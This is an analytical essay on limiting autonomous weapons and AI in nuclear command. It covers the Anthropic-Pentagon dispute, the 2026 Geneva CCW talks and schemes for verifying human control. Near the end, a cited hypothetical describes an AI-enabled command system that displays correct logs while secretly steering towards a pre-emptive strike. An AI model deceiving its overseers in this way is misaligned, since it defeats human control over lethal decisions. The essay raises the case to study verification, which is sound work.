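A supplier tried to set a stricter limit by contract. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses and argued that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. As Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk, Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because it thought the technology was not yet reliable enough, and it did not rule them out permanently. McGuire thinks the United States will probably need such weapons eventually and that a flat refusal is not militarily viable.

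The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. Early court rulings were split, and the dispute was still unresolved in the spring. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the dispute to the Senate text. Section 1647 would prohibit lethal force by autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This limit is weaker than the one Anthropic wanted, because a fully autonomous weapon can meet it.

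The Pentagon has a point about accountability, since voters can remove a government but not a software company. Anthropic knows more than most officials about how its models fail, which is a good reason to take its warning seriously. But a contract is an unreliable way to enforce the limit. The military can buy from a competitor that sets fewer conditions, and the supplier may not know how the military uses its models on classified networks, as Anthropic's experience in the war with Iran suggests.

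### What foreign governments can learn from an American rule

Other governments, such as China's, can learn from the published directive that the United States permits autonomous weapons, which kinds need special approval and who gives it. A statute would give them more information about future US policy, because it is harder to undo than a directive. The deputy secretary of defence approved the current directive, and a presidential memorandum was enough to order its revision.

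How much this reassures a rival depends on what the country adopting the rule gives up. The ban on AI launch decisions, like the 2022 pledge, is easy to believe because the military gives up little by accepting it. But the Pentagon wants autonomous drones in large numbers, and both the directive and section 1647 leave most of the choice about them to commanders. A rival that fears a swarm of American drones would learn from section 1647 that American policy is to use autonomy as much as practicable.

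Under another clause in Section 1647, its limits do not prevent the lawful use of military systems, or the rapid deployment of AI-based ones, in a crisis, conflict or war. The section is written as a temporary measure, to last until the technology needs less direct oversight. Lawyers might read the wartime clause narrowly, but a foreign government could reasonably assume that the Pentagon would read it broadly. Limits that loosen in wartime would give that government little reassurance, because it would face the weapons during a war.

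An American law would not bind Russia or China. Supporters could still argue that the United States should adopt one, because safer weapons protect American troops and civilians whatever an enemy does. That argument works well for rules on testing and incident reports, but less well for a rule that requires human approval in a fast battle, where an enemy without such a rule might shoot first.

Foreign governments would find it hard to confirm even strict compliance. Congress can demand the annual reports and question officials in secret, but the repository would be subject to classification rules, and foreign governments would have no right to its contents. If the Pentagon announced that every autonomous weapon had passed its review, China would still not know which weapons the Pentagon had counted as autonomous.

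## The Geneva negotiations on autonomous weapons

Unlike an American directive, a treaty could give foreign governments a legal right to object if a state drops its human-in-the-loop rule. States have discussed a possible treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In September 2026 the convention's 128 parties agreed on a definition of these weapons and some general principles. In November they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty and settled for two more years of work on an "instrument" that may or may not be binding.

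### How the convention works

The CCW is a short framework treaty from 1980. Its rules on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, are in attached protocols. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols but can choose which, and a new protocol binds only the states that consent to it.

The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. This gives a government more power than it needs to protect its own freedom of action. Russia would not be bound by a protocol on autonomous weapons if it let the protocol pass and then declined to join. By objecting, Russia also stops the other 127 parties from adopting one under the convention.

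Procedural decisions also require consensus. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the parties' annual meeting unless the others restricted observers' participation, so the delegates met informally, as Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*.

Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol, but the conference must adopt the protocol in the same manner as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus. Opponents could therefore probably still block a protocol, even though they could not stop the conference from meeting. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Panama suggested exploring this route, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

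### From expert meetings to an agreed text

The parties held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019, but the review conference of December 2021 ended without binding controls, as Klare (2022) reports in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*.

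In 2023 the parties gave the group the narrower task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The elements would be parts of a possible agreement. The mandate left open whether that agreement would be a treaty, so governments with opposite aims could accept it.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, drafted a "rolling text" and revised it over three years of meetings. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate an instrument based on that text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. By August 2026, the coalition counted over 70 such states (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

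Delegates bargained hard over how to describe the human role. In March 2026 the American delegation reportedly opposed the phrase "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead. The agreed text refers to "control and human judgment", which includes the noun each side wanted but applies "human" only to "judgment".

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

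### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks. A United Nations transcript shows that, before the group adopted the final version, in den Bosch put on record how it had understood the definition.

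He explained that the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. On this reading, the Phalanx appears to be an autonomous weapon even in manual mode, because the gun is capable of finding and attacking targets by itself.

His explanation treats groups of targets almost as the Pentagon's directive does. Sending a drone against a particular formation that planners have identified does not by itself make the drone autonomous, but sending it to attack any tank of a certain model does. The Senate committee's exemption for "autonomous terminal guidance" would move American law away from the line that American diplomats accepted in Geneva.

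### What the text would prohibit and restrict

Many governments favour a two-tier approach, which would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulate the rest. Spain and France both said the September text follows this structure. The effect of this approach depends on which weapons it bans.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. In August ICRC (2026) urged states to keep the prohibitions in the July draft. The final text contains neither ban. The prohibitions in it mostly restate existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks on civilians. Brazil thought the text fell short even of existing law, because it no longer included the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

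The Red Cross proposal would forbid a sentry gun that shoots anyone approaching a base, no matter how accurate it is. The September text would let a state deploy the gun if the state judged that the gun could distinguish soldiers from civilians well enough to comply with the law.

The table compares the agreed text with what other governments or the Red Cross wanted to add.

| Subject | Agreed text, September 2026 | Left out |
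|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | Existing rules of war, applied to autonomous weapons | Bans on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people |
| Human role | Control and human judgment, as needed to comply with the law | Detailed guidance on how to exercise them; human approval of major changes to a weapon's mission or targets |
| Reducing risk | Measures throughout a weapon's life, including limits on bias; users must be able to understand its likely effects | Reliability, predictability and traceability |
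| Legal review | Each state reviews weapons under its own obligations | A new review after a weapon has been modified |
| Accountability | People remain responsible and cannot transfer that duty to a machine | Practical steps for establishing who was responsible |

The text does not require a human in the loop. Italy noted that people can exercise judgment and control directly or indirectly, so a commander could set a drone's area, duration and type of target and then let it select targets. Turkey stated for the record that the text does not require constant human control and does not rule out autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised. No delegation objected when the chair invited further comments.

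The missing rule on modifications matters because software is easy to change. If a military reprograms a tank-hunting drone to attack lorries, the first review will have done little to assess the new risk, because civilian lorries resemble military ones much more than family cars resemble tanks. The Pentagon's directive would require another senior review in that case, which makes it stricter than the international text on this point. In Geneva, American diplomats said the group needed more time to decide when and how states should review modified systems.

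### The review conference of November 2026

The review conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states negotiate a binding treaty within a year. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (quoted in Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Jurist reported that, halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

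Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates talked informally, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Diplomats quoted by the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering, but said the Americans were looking for a statement everyone could accept. Bot Mutiny, summarising the Guardian's report in *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), found no Russian response in it.

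Reports differ on where France and Germany stood. The Guardian listed both among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. According to Stanciuc, Politico reported that France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. France had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, so it was probably more flexible than the Guardian's list suggests.

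By Friday evening negotiators were considering a non-binding deal, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The conference reached its decision before 5 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November.

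Under that decision, the expert group will "elaborate" an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028, but the mandate does not mention a legally binding one. Jurist reports that, in the draft final document, states put off choosing between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the group has finished drafting. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", but the Red Cross said it regretted the outcome. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could see the glass as half empty.

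The new mandate is a modest advance because the group will now draft an instrument instead of a list of elements for one. A United Nations committee told to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime did produce a binding treaty, but its mandate, unlike this one, specified a convention from the start.

The CCW has left the legal form of an agreement open before. In 2002 the parties agreed to negotiate "an instrument" on explosives left behind after wars, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol. Russia and the United States were both willing to accept it. In 2028 either of them could again block a binding text, and the November decision does not make this less likely.

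### The case for binding rules

The Red Cross's best argument starts from a commander's legal duty to judge, before an attack, whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to make those judgments without knowing exactly what it will strike, when or where. Existing law does not specify how much uncertainty is allowed.

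One military might let a drone search an empty stretch of desert for ten minutes, while another lets one search a city for two days. Both could say they had complied with the law. A treaty could limit the area, duration and types of target, which would give officers clearer instructions and other governments a standard for complaints. Austria warned that without common rules, states would develop a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

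The case for a separate ban on targeting people relies partly on the limits of sensors. Critics cited by Swissinfo doubt that autonomous weapons can, in real time, tell a fighter from a wounded soldier, whom the law protects. Many supporters of the ban also think it is wrong in principle to let software choose which people to kill, so better sensors would not satisfy them.

These proposals have their own difficulties. A weapon aimed at vehicles will also kill the people inside, so a ban on targeting people would depend on what the sensors are set to detect rather than on who dies. Negotiators would also have to decide how unpredictable a weapon can be before the ban applies, since no weapon is perfectly predictable. Norway argues that treaty negotiations are the right place to settle such questions. The Red Cross agrees, and its delegate said repeatedly in September that the group's preparatory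 work was finished.

### The American case for voluntary norms

American diplomats argue that states still have legal and technical questions to resolve before they can write good rules. They want smaller groups of specialists to work on these questions, with more meetings each year. They also propose that states voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the laws of war to autonomous weapons. This could build confidence and show which practices work.

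There is a reasonable case for guidelines instead of a treaty. The weapons are changing quickly, and guidelines are easier to revise. If a treaty banned a type of weapon guidance that later proved better at avoiding civilians, its parties would have to give up the safer weapon or wait for an amendment. Guidelines that the main military powers follow might also protect more civilians than a strict treaty they refuse to join. The expert group agreed on a definition after years of failing to do so, which suggests that patient technical work can produce results.

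Guidelines, like other political commitments, are easy to drop when following them becomes a disadvantage. Five years is also a long time for this technology. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who took part in negotiating the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. States that want a treaty can move that quickly, but it is unclear how long it would take to persuade the United States.

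The American delegation also said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons in meetings that week. The United States remained reluctant to accept a treaty.

### The Russian case for existing law

Russia says the laws of war already apply in full to weapons that use AI, and that it has seen no convincing reason to add restrictions in advance. It argues that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful to civilians. It accepts that human control is important for complying with the law, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

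The first part of this argument is stronger than campaigners sometimes acknowledge. An unlawful attack on a school is still unlawful if a program chose the target. Russia's complaint about "meaningful human control" also has some force, because the phrase has no agreed legal definition. If a treaty used it without defining it, two enemies could accuse each other of violations without either knowing how to comply.

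The laws of war already use imprecise terms. They forbid "excessive" harm to civilians without giving a number, and Russia accepts them. Negotiators could also define human control through specific conditions, such as a time limit or a working means of stopping the weapon. Russia criticises the lack of a definition, but by blocking negotiations it prevents other states from agreeing on one.

If each state could choose its own form of control, the rule would require very little. A military could launch a drone, never check on it again, and say that choosing the launch time was its form of control.

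### China, India, Israel and Ukraine

China said in September that it supported further development of rules within the CCW and wanted a new mandate that everyone could accept. According to the Guardian, it was among the states that expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol in November. This could be a smaller concession than it sounds. In 2022 China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons with five characteristics, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. If a weapon must have all five to fall under the ban, any drone that can be switched off would be exempt.

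India called the September text a "strong and carefully balanced foundation" but supported further deliberation instead of treaty negotiations. Its ambassador said that states face different security conditions, that new rules should not impede legitimate research, and that states should not stigmatise the technology. India also wanted the group to compare how governments apply the agreed principles at home, an idea similar to the American proposal for voluntary exchanges.

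Israel welcomed the text and said it was ready for more discussion, but stressed that the outcome left open what form any agreement would take. In November, Israel, the United States and Russia opposed binding measures, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

The Guardian listed Ukraine among the countries that supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one. This is surprising for a country at war, especially since news outlets have reported that some Ukrainian drones use AI. But Ukraine might accept a protocol that regulated its drones and still reject one that banned them.

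### The General Assembly and a treaty outside the CCW

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block it. It has adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Russia voted against the first two and argued in its Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) that they were meant to undermine the Geneva talks. In 2025 the Assembly's members also held consultations on the subject in New York, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) describe in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*.

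The 2025 resolution, which 156 states supported, called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". In October 2026, about three weeks before the review conference, 163 states, more than four-fifths of the UN's members, voted for the latest resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These votes show that most governments want rules, but they do not commit any state to a treaty. The coalition counted far fewer states, 98, as open to a binding instrument in Geneva, partly because many UN members are not parties to the CCW.

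Supporters could ask the Assembly to start treaty negotiations, or hold their own conference, as governments did for the landmine treaty. Amnesty International UK reported in 2021 that campaigners thought a separate process might be necessary. After November, their case is stronger because the CCW took three years to agree on the elements and will spend two more on an instrument whose legal force is undecided.

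Leaving the CCW has drawbacks too. South Africa supports a negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the talks to another forum, because competing forums could deepen the divisions between states. India and South Korea also fear parallel sets of rules. Russia says talks outside the CCW would be counterproductive, but it also benefits most from a forum in which it has a veto.

### Whether a treaty would bind anyone who matters

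Singapore's delegate objected in September that a treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states with significant capabilities did not join. If the United States, Russia, China and Israel all stayed out, the treaty would not require any of them to change their weapons.

The treaty could still affect them indirectly. If it banned its members from selling parts for prohibited weapons or helping other states use them, a company in Belgium could not supply the guidance system for an American anti-personnel drone. A member that hosted foreign troops might have to refuse to let them launch such drones from its territory. American planners who wanted to fight alongside these allies would then have a practical reason to keep a person in the loop for some missions.

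It would also bind states that do not yet have these weapons. Autonomous drones require much less money and industry than nuclear missiles, so many states that matter little today could matter by 2036. A government may find it easier to give up a weapon before its armed forces have bought it and built their plans around it.

A widely accepted treaty can sometimes become customary law, which binds even states that never joined. This is less likely without the main military powers, because courts look at the practice of the states most affected. Even if a customary rule forms, a state that objects persistently can usually escape it. In September, Turkey prepared for the possibility of such a rule by stating that its acceptance of the word "must" in the text did not mean it recognised those provisions as customary law for everyone.

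The treaty would be weakest between rivals when one of them has not joined. A country that expects to fight Russia would have to weigh the military advantage of autonomy against joining a treaty that did not bind Russia. Some of the countries most likely to need these weapons would therefore stay out or insist on the right to withdraw. So the treaty might bind many states and shape the arms trade without restraining the rivalry between the United States, Russia and China.

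A CCW text that both the United States and Russia accept would cover the states that matter most now, but judging by what happened in September, it would largely repeat duties those states already have.

### What the drafts contain on verification

In den Bosch's summary of the September text lists no inspections, no mandatory data exchange and no body to judge whether states comply. The CCW's existing protocols do not provide for inspectors either. Each state would review its own weapons and investigate its own failures. Turkey, which makes and exports drones, said that nothing in the text requires states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

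The governments that complained about what had been cut from the text asked for rules on how militaries should design, test and supervise their own weapons, but not for inspections. The voluntary exchanges that the United States and India suggested would let governments describe their practices to each other, without giving anyone the right to check those descriptions.

Traceability would have come closest to providing evidence. Mexico, Brazil and Ireland regretted its removal from the text. If it had stayed, and a later treaty had made it binding, militaries would have had to keep the records needed to reconstruct how a weapon came to attack a particular target, though foreign governments would still have had no right to see them.

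## How compliance could be checked

The text that states agreed in Geneva leaves each government to review its own weapons. If a later treaty allowed inspections, they would be harder to carry out than inspections of missile limits. In the main American-Russian missile treaties, each side declared where its missiles were and let the other visit some of the sites, mostly to count and measure (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). The treaties allowed between 10 and 28 visits a year, and each side used satellites to look for missiles elsewhere.

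Human approval is harder to verify than a count of missiles, because a drone that waits for a person's approval today could attack without it tomorrow and look the same. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) compares the conversion to throwing a software switch. Gubrud and Altmann belong to a group of scientists and other academics who want a ban on autonomous weapons.

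Inspectors could ask to read the software, but armed forces would see that as far too intrusive. Even if they agreed, they could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left, as Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible*. A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and for attachment points under the wings. But about 40 countries already have armed drones and won't give them up soon.

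In *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons* (2026), the former US Air Force secretary doubts that effective arms control is possible because he can't draw a line between the autonomous systems that armies already use and those a treaty would ban. Even a "defensive" system can shoot down an airliner. Gubrud (2014) proposed in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that inspectors check whether a person controlled each attack instead of trying to classify each weapon. That avoids most of Kendall's problem, though a treaty would still have to define exceptions, such as the Phalanx.

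### Lin's case that limits on nuclear AI are unverifiable

Herbert Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". States could use satellites to watch a rival build silos and submarines, but AI development takes place indoors, and much of it is for civilian purposes. Inspectors who got inside would learn little, because they can't tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code running on it, and a determined state could disguise the purpose of that code fairly easily. Lin therefore advises states not to rely on such agreements.

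Lin's argument is strongest against limits on what software may do, such as a ban on AI that interprets radar data or ranks targets. He is thinking mainly of AI that would help one state destroy another's nuclear forces in a first strike. A rule that a person must order a launch is different because it requires people to do something. Lin himself notes that in every known nuclear command system, the leader's order passes down a human chain of command to the launchers. Those people have to be somewhere, receive messages and act on them, and outsiders could observe some of this. They could not easily observe a hidden second route that bypasses those people.

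Lin also has "high-confidence" verification in mind. The American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, quoted in Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021), set a lower standard. He said a state should be able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side any benefit. Evidence that arrives months later might meet that standard for drones, since one unapproved attack rarely decides a war. It would not meet it for nuclear weapons, because a single automatic launch could be the disaster the rule was meant to prevent.

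### Sealed records of drone attacks

Gubrud and Altmann's scheme for drones relies on records that a military keeps secret but cannot later alter without inspectors noticing. The scheme uses a hash, a short string of characters that a mathematical function computes from a file. In Mittelsteadt's example, the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis become a string of 64 characters. Changing one letter would produce a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the text. A state that hands over the hash therefore commits itself to one version of the record without revealing it.

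With the details that Altmann added in 2024, the scheme works like this:

1. The drone's control station records what the operator saw, the commands that went in and out, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The operator and the commander each have an identity code, perhaps stored in a physical key that the weapon needs in order to work.
2. When the operator orders the attack, a device at the station stores a hash of the record and the exact time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because everyone would know how its hardware and software work.
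3. A second glass box on the drone stores the time at which the weapon fires and a hash of the drone's own data. Immediately after the attack, the station sends its hash and time stamp to the drone's box, which shows that the two were in contact.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically to collect the hashes and check that the boxes still work. The military keeps the original records.
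5. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the organisation asks for the originals of certain attacks. It computes the hashes again and compares them with those it collected.

Suppose the station's box shows that an operator gave the order to fire at 14:03:12. That order could have caused a drone to fire at a lorry at 14:03:20, but not at 14:03:05. If officials later edited the video to add a gun to the lorry, the edited video's hash would not match the original's.

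Altmann expects the extra cost to be small because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks. A drone that destroys itself when it hits the target would instead have to send its data to the station before the attack. Nobody has yet shown that the whole system works in the field. Altmann wants engineers to test it in simulations first and to study systematically how a state might cheat.

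Someone could cheat by falsifying the record before the station hashes it. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the file since the attack, but a program could have sent the command attributed to the operator while the recorder received an old video of somebody's hands. The cheat would have to prepare the false record in advance and make it match the drone's data, which is possible but harder than editing a file afterwards.

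Both sides also have to trust the glass boxes. If the inspected military builds them, inspectors may suspect a hidden flaw, and if the inspectors build them, the military may suspect a hidden transmitter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses a similar problem in data centres by proposing a device that both sides can trust to tap network traffic and process it for later checks. The design is only schematic, and a box on a drone would also have to be light and survive combat.

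### What a random audit would find

The treaty organisation could not examine every attack in a large war. Gubrud suggests that, besides investigating suspicious cases, it could carry out a quota of random checks. Suppose a military has logged 1,000 attacks, 20 of which lacked a person's approval. If inspectors pick 100 different records at random, they have about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one violation.

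| Attacks without approval | Records audited | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 among 1,000 logged attacks | 50 | 65% |
| 20 among 1,000 logged attacks | 100 | 88% |
| 20 among 1,000 logged attacks | 200 | 99% |
| 5 among 1,000 logged attacks | 100 | 41% |
| 20 among 1,000 logged attacks, but inspectors recognise a violation only half the time | 100 | 64% |
| 20 in total, of which the military keeps 15 out of the log | 100 | 42% |
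| 20 in total, all kept out of the log | Any number | 0% |

The audit works almost as well for a much larger war. If 2,000 of 100,000 logged attacks lacked approval, a sample of 100 would have an 87 percent chance of including at least one of them. Scale matters because Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million drones.

The figures are valid only if inspectors choose the records after they have collected the hashes. Otherwise, the military could alter the records it knew they would request. The treaty also needs a rule for missing records. If a military could claim without penalty that the enemy had destroyed a control station, it could withhold any records that showed violations. But it would be unfair to treat every missing record as proof of guilt, because some stations will be destroyed in a war. The organisation could compare the number of missing records with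 the damage that the military reported at the time.

### What the log shows about judgment

A complete and accurate log shows that someone pressed a button, but not that the person thought about the target. The Patriot shootdowns and the Minab strike exposed this weakness.

The records could still provide some evidence. If an operator approved 40 targets in two minutes, inspectors would know that the operator spent an average of three seconds on each. Inspectors could also see which images the operator had opened and how often operators on that system refused a target. Gubrud and Altmann would also require one unmistakable action to select a target and another to start the attack, and a log could confirm that the operator took both.

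A much stricter proposed standard would require the commander to hold fire without enough information to tell fighters from civilians independently of a machine's assessment. A log could show whether raw images were on the screen. But a military could meet any minimum review time by making its operators wait, whether or not they looked at anything.

Exercises with planted false targets would give better evidence of judgment, but a military would be reluctant to let a rival watch them and learn which kinds of decoy fool its operators.

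Fujimoto and Benz describe a further danger with advanced models. They imagine an AI-enabled nuclear command system that displays logs of correct authentication and exchanges with an ally, while the model has in fact discounted the ally's confirmation and is steering towards a pre-emptive strike. In such a case, an inspector could not tell where a recommendation had come from, even with a perfect record of the screen.

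### Unlogged attacks and recovered drones

A military could break the rule without falsifying its log by leaving the glass boxes off some of its drones. Baker's history of nuclear inspections suggests that this is the bigger risk. Under the standard inspection agreements, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site that inspectors were checking. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities instead, and inspectors assigned to check declared sites missed them.

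To find unlogged attacks, inspectors need a list of attacks compiled independently of the military's log. Wreckage, satellite images and witnesses could supply part of it. If a drone hit a bridge and no hash has a matching time, the military would have to explain why, even before anyone knows whether a person approved the attack.

Wreckage may also show how a drone worked. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) proposes examining drones that crash or get shot down, since armies that use drones heavily lose many of them. Investigators may recover flight logs, images and video. A drone that had no way to receive commands from a person would be strong evidence of autonomy, but a treaty would have to allow for weapons whose target a person had approved before launch.

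Kallenborn also treats the absence of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that a drone could not attack autonomously. That seems too confident for small drones, because Mittelsteadt notes that ordinary processors can run AI more slowly and may be enough for lightweight systems. The presence of an AI chip is weak evidence of whether a drone could attack autonomously, since the chip may only help it home in on a target that a person chose.

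A weapon's behaviour in battle can also suggest that no person is controlling it. A drone that reacts within a fraction of a second probably did not wait for a person to decide. Altmann would also look for a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the available operators could control. Hundreds of drones flying together are weaker evidence, because they may be following programmed routes, but it is more suspicious if they change course together when something unexpected happens.

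Such investigations can be inconclusive, as a case from Libya shows. A United Nations report in March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it that way, but acknowledged that Turkish drones were capable of it. Without a sealed record of the attack, investigators had to infer what had happened from what the drone could do. Advanced military drones may be even harder to examine because they can encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

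A large secret programme would leave more traces than a single attack. Gubrud and Altmann expect that effective autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which intelligence agencies might notice. They also propose requiring soldiers and citizens to report violations. Such a duty could help where many people know about a programme, but a soldier in an authoritarian state would take a great risk by doing so.

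Baker draws a more hopeful lesson from how nuclear inspections improved. After Iraq nearly built a bomb despite being under inspection, governments gave inspectors access to many more places, often at 24 hours' notice. All the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. States could start in the same way by voluntarily giving hashes to an intermediary they trust, as Altmann suggests, and add compulsory audits later. However, Baker's optimism about AI concerns data centres with thousands of specialised chips, which are far harder to hide than the computer in a drone.

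### Inspecting part of the weapon

Mittelsteadt thinks inspectors could learn something useful before an attack without reading all of a weapon's code. They need to know what can make a drone fire, but not how unrelated subsystems, such as fuel management, work. He would therefore divide the drone into "quarantine zones", which stay secret and which inspectors assume may contain AI, and "verification zones", which they may examine.

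The part that releases the weapon would be in a verification zone, and inspectors would trace where its instructions come from. If an order to fire could come from a quarantine zone, they could not rule out that AI had given it. A checkpoint between the zones could let navigation software send the target's coordinates but not an order to fire.

| Mechanism | What inspectors would check | Main weakness |
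|---|---|---|
| Verification zones and checkpoints | Whether the order to fire can come only from a person's controls | Many current weapons are too interconnected to divide this way, and opening them up creates a risk of hacking |
| Chip inspection | Whether the firing system contains AI chips or has a connection to any | Ordinary processors can also run AI |
| Code hashing | Whether the code has changed since the last visit | A changed hash does not show what changed |
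| Scrambled code that still runs | Whether today's code matches a stored copy that inspectors can't read | Experts could unscramble the best versions in about a day when Mittelsteadt wrote |
| Sensors for electronic emissions | Whether the processor gives off the same radiation patterns as before | Wear, power lines and jamming equipment also change the patterns |

Researchers funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used a method similar to the last mechanism to detect malicious software more than 99 percent of the time, though conditions would be less controlled for a drone in combat.

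Code hashing and emission sensors would help most with equipment that rarely changes. Armies at war may update their drones every few weeks to counter new jamming, and each legitimate update would set off the same alert as a violation. Inspectors would have to examine the new version or accept it on trust. The checkpoint is more promising because it could stay the same while the navigation and targeting software around it changed. But it would only confirm that a signal had come from the operator's controls, so inspectors would also have to check that no program was connected to those controls.

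### Launch crews, exercises and managed access

Sealed records are of little use after a nuclear launch, so evidence about nuclear forces has to come beforehand. Nuclear powers could invite foreign officers to watch launch drills, as European states already observe each other's conventional manoeuvres under the Vienna Document. The officers could see an order arrive, the crew authenticate it, and the drill stop if the crew refused. During the 1984 rehearsal of Perimeter, an observer in the bunker might have seen who or what ordered the second launch, which American tracking could not show.

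However, the host would choose what to show, and a state with both a human procedure and an automatic one would demonstrate the human one. Letting visitors choose the launch post at short notice would make a demonstration harder to stage, but would not reveal equipment that operates only in wartime.

Inspectors could also confirm that people staff the launch posts by checking rosters, living quarters and communications, and satellite images might show the vehicles that bring new crews. This would be good evidence that the posts have crews, but not that the missiles can't be launched without them. Perimeter's command rockets, for example, bypassed the local crews.

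Two-person procedures are also hard to verify fully. In an American launch centre for land-based missiles, two officers must turn their keys together. Inspectors could ask for a test on disconnected equipment in which only one officer turns a key, and confirm that nothing happens. The test would show how the control panel works, but not whether an order could reach the missile by another route. The procedure is also mainly meant to stop one officer from acting alone, so it would not stop two officers from carrying out a valid order based on a false alarm.

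Hosts could limit what visitors learn through managed access, which lets inspectors check what the treaty requires while the host hides everything else. Fujimoto and Benz give an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, without opening either missile.

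In nuclear command, a host could cover the screens and maps and show inspectors only that the warning computers have no cable to the launch network. This would partly verify the "firebreak" that Kimball proposes. But the neutron detector worked because the two missiles differed physically in a way that was hard to fake. There is no comparable physical difference between a launch order composed by a person and one composed by a program.

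Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to lead the development of better ways to check compliance, since diplomats and weapons inspectors can't do it alone. Rivals would have to agree on which parts of a military system to share, such as its code, training data or logs, and find ways to examine them without exposing the rest. Research to explain what happens inside AI models has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. Better explanations would help most with AI that advises leaders, where the question is why a model recommended something.

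Another proposal is to monitor the computing power that militaries use to develop AI. This might reveal large projects, but it would provide little evidence of human control, because software that recognises a tank can run on a small chip.

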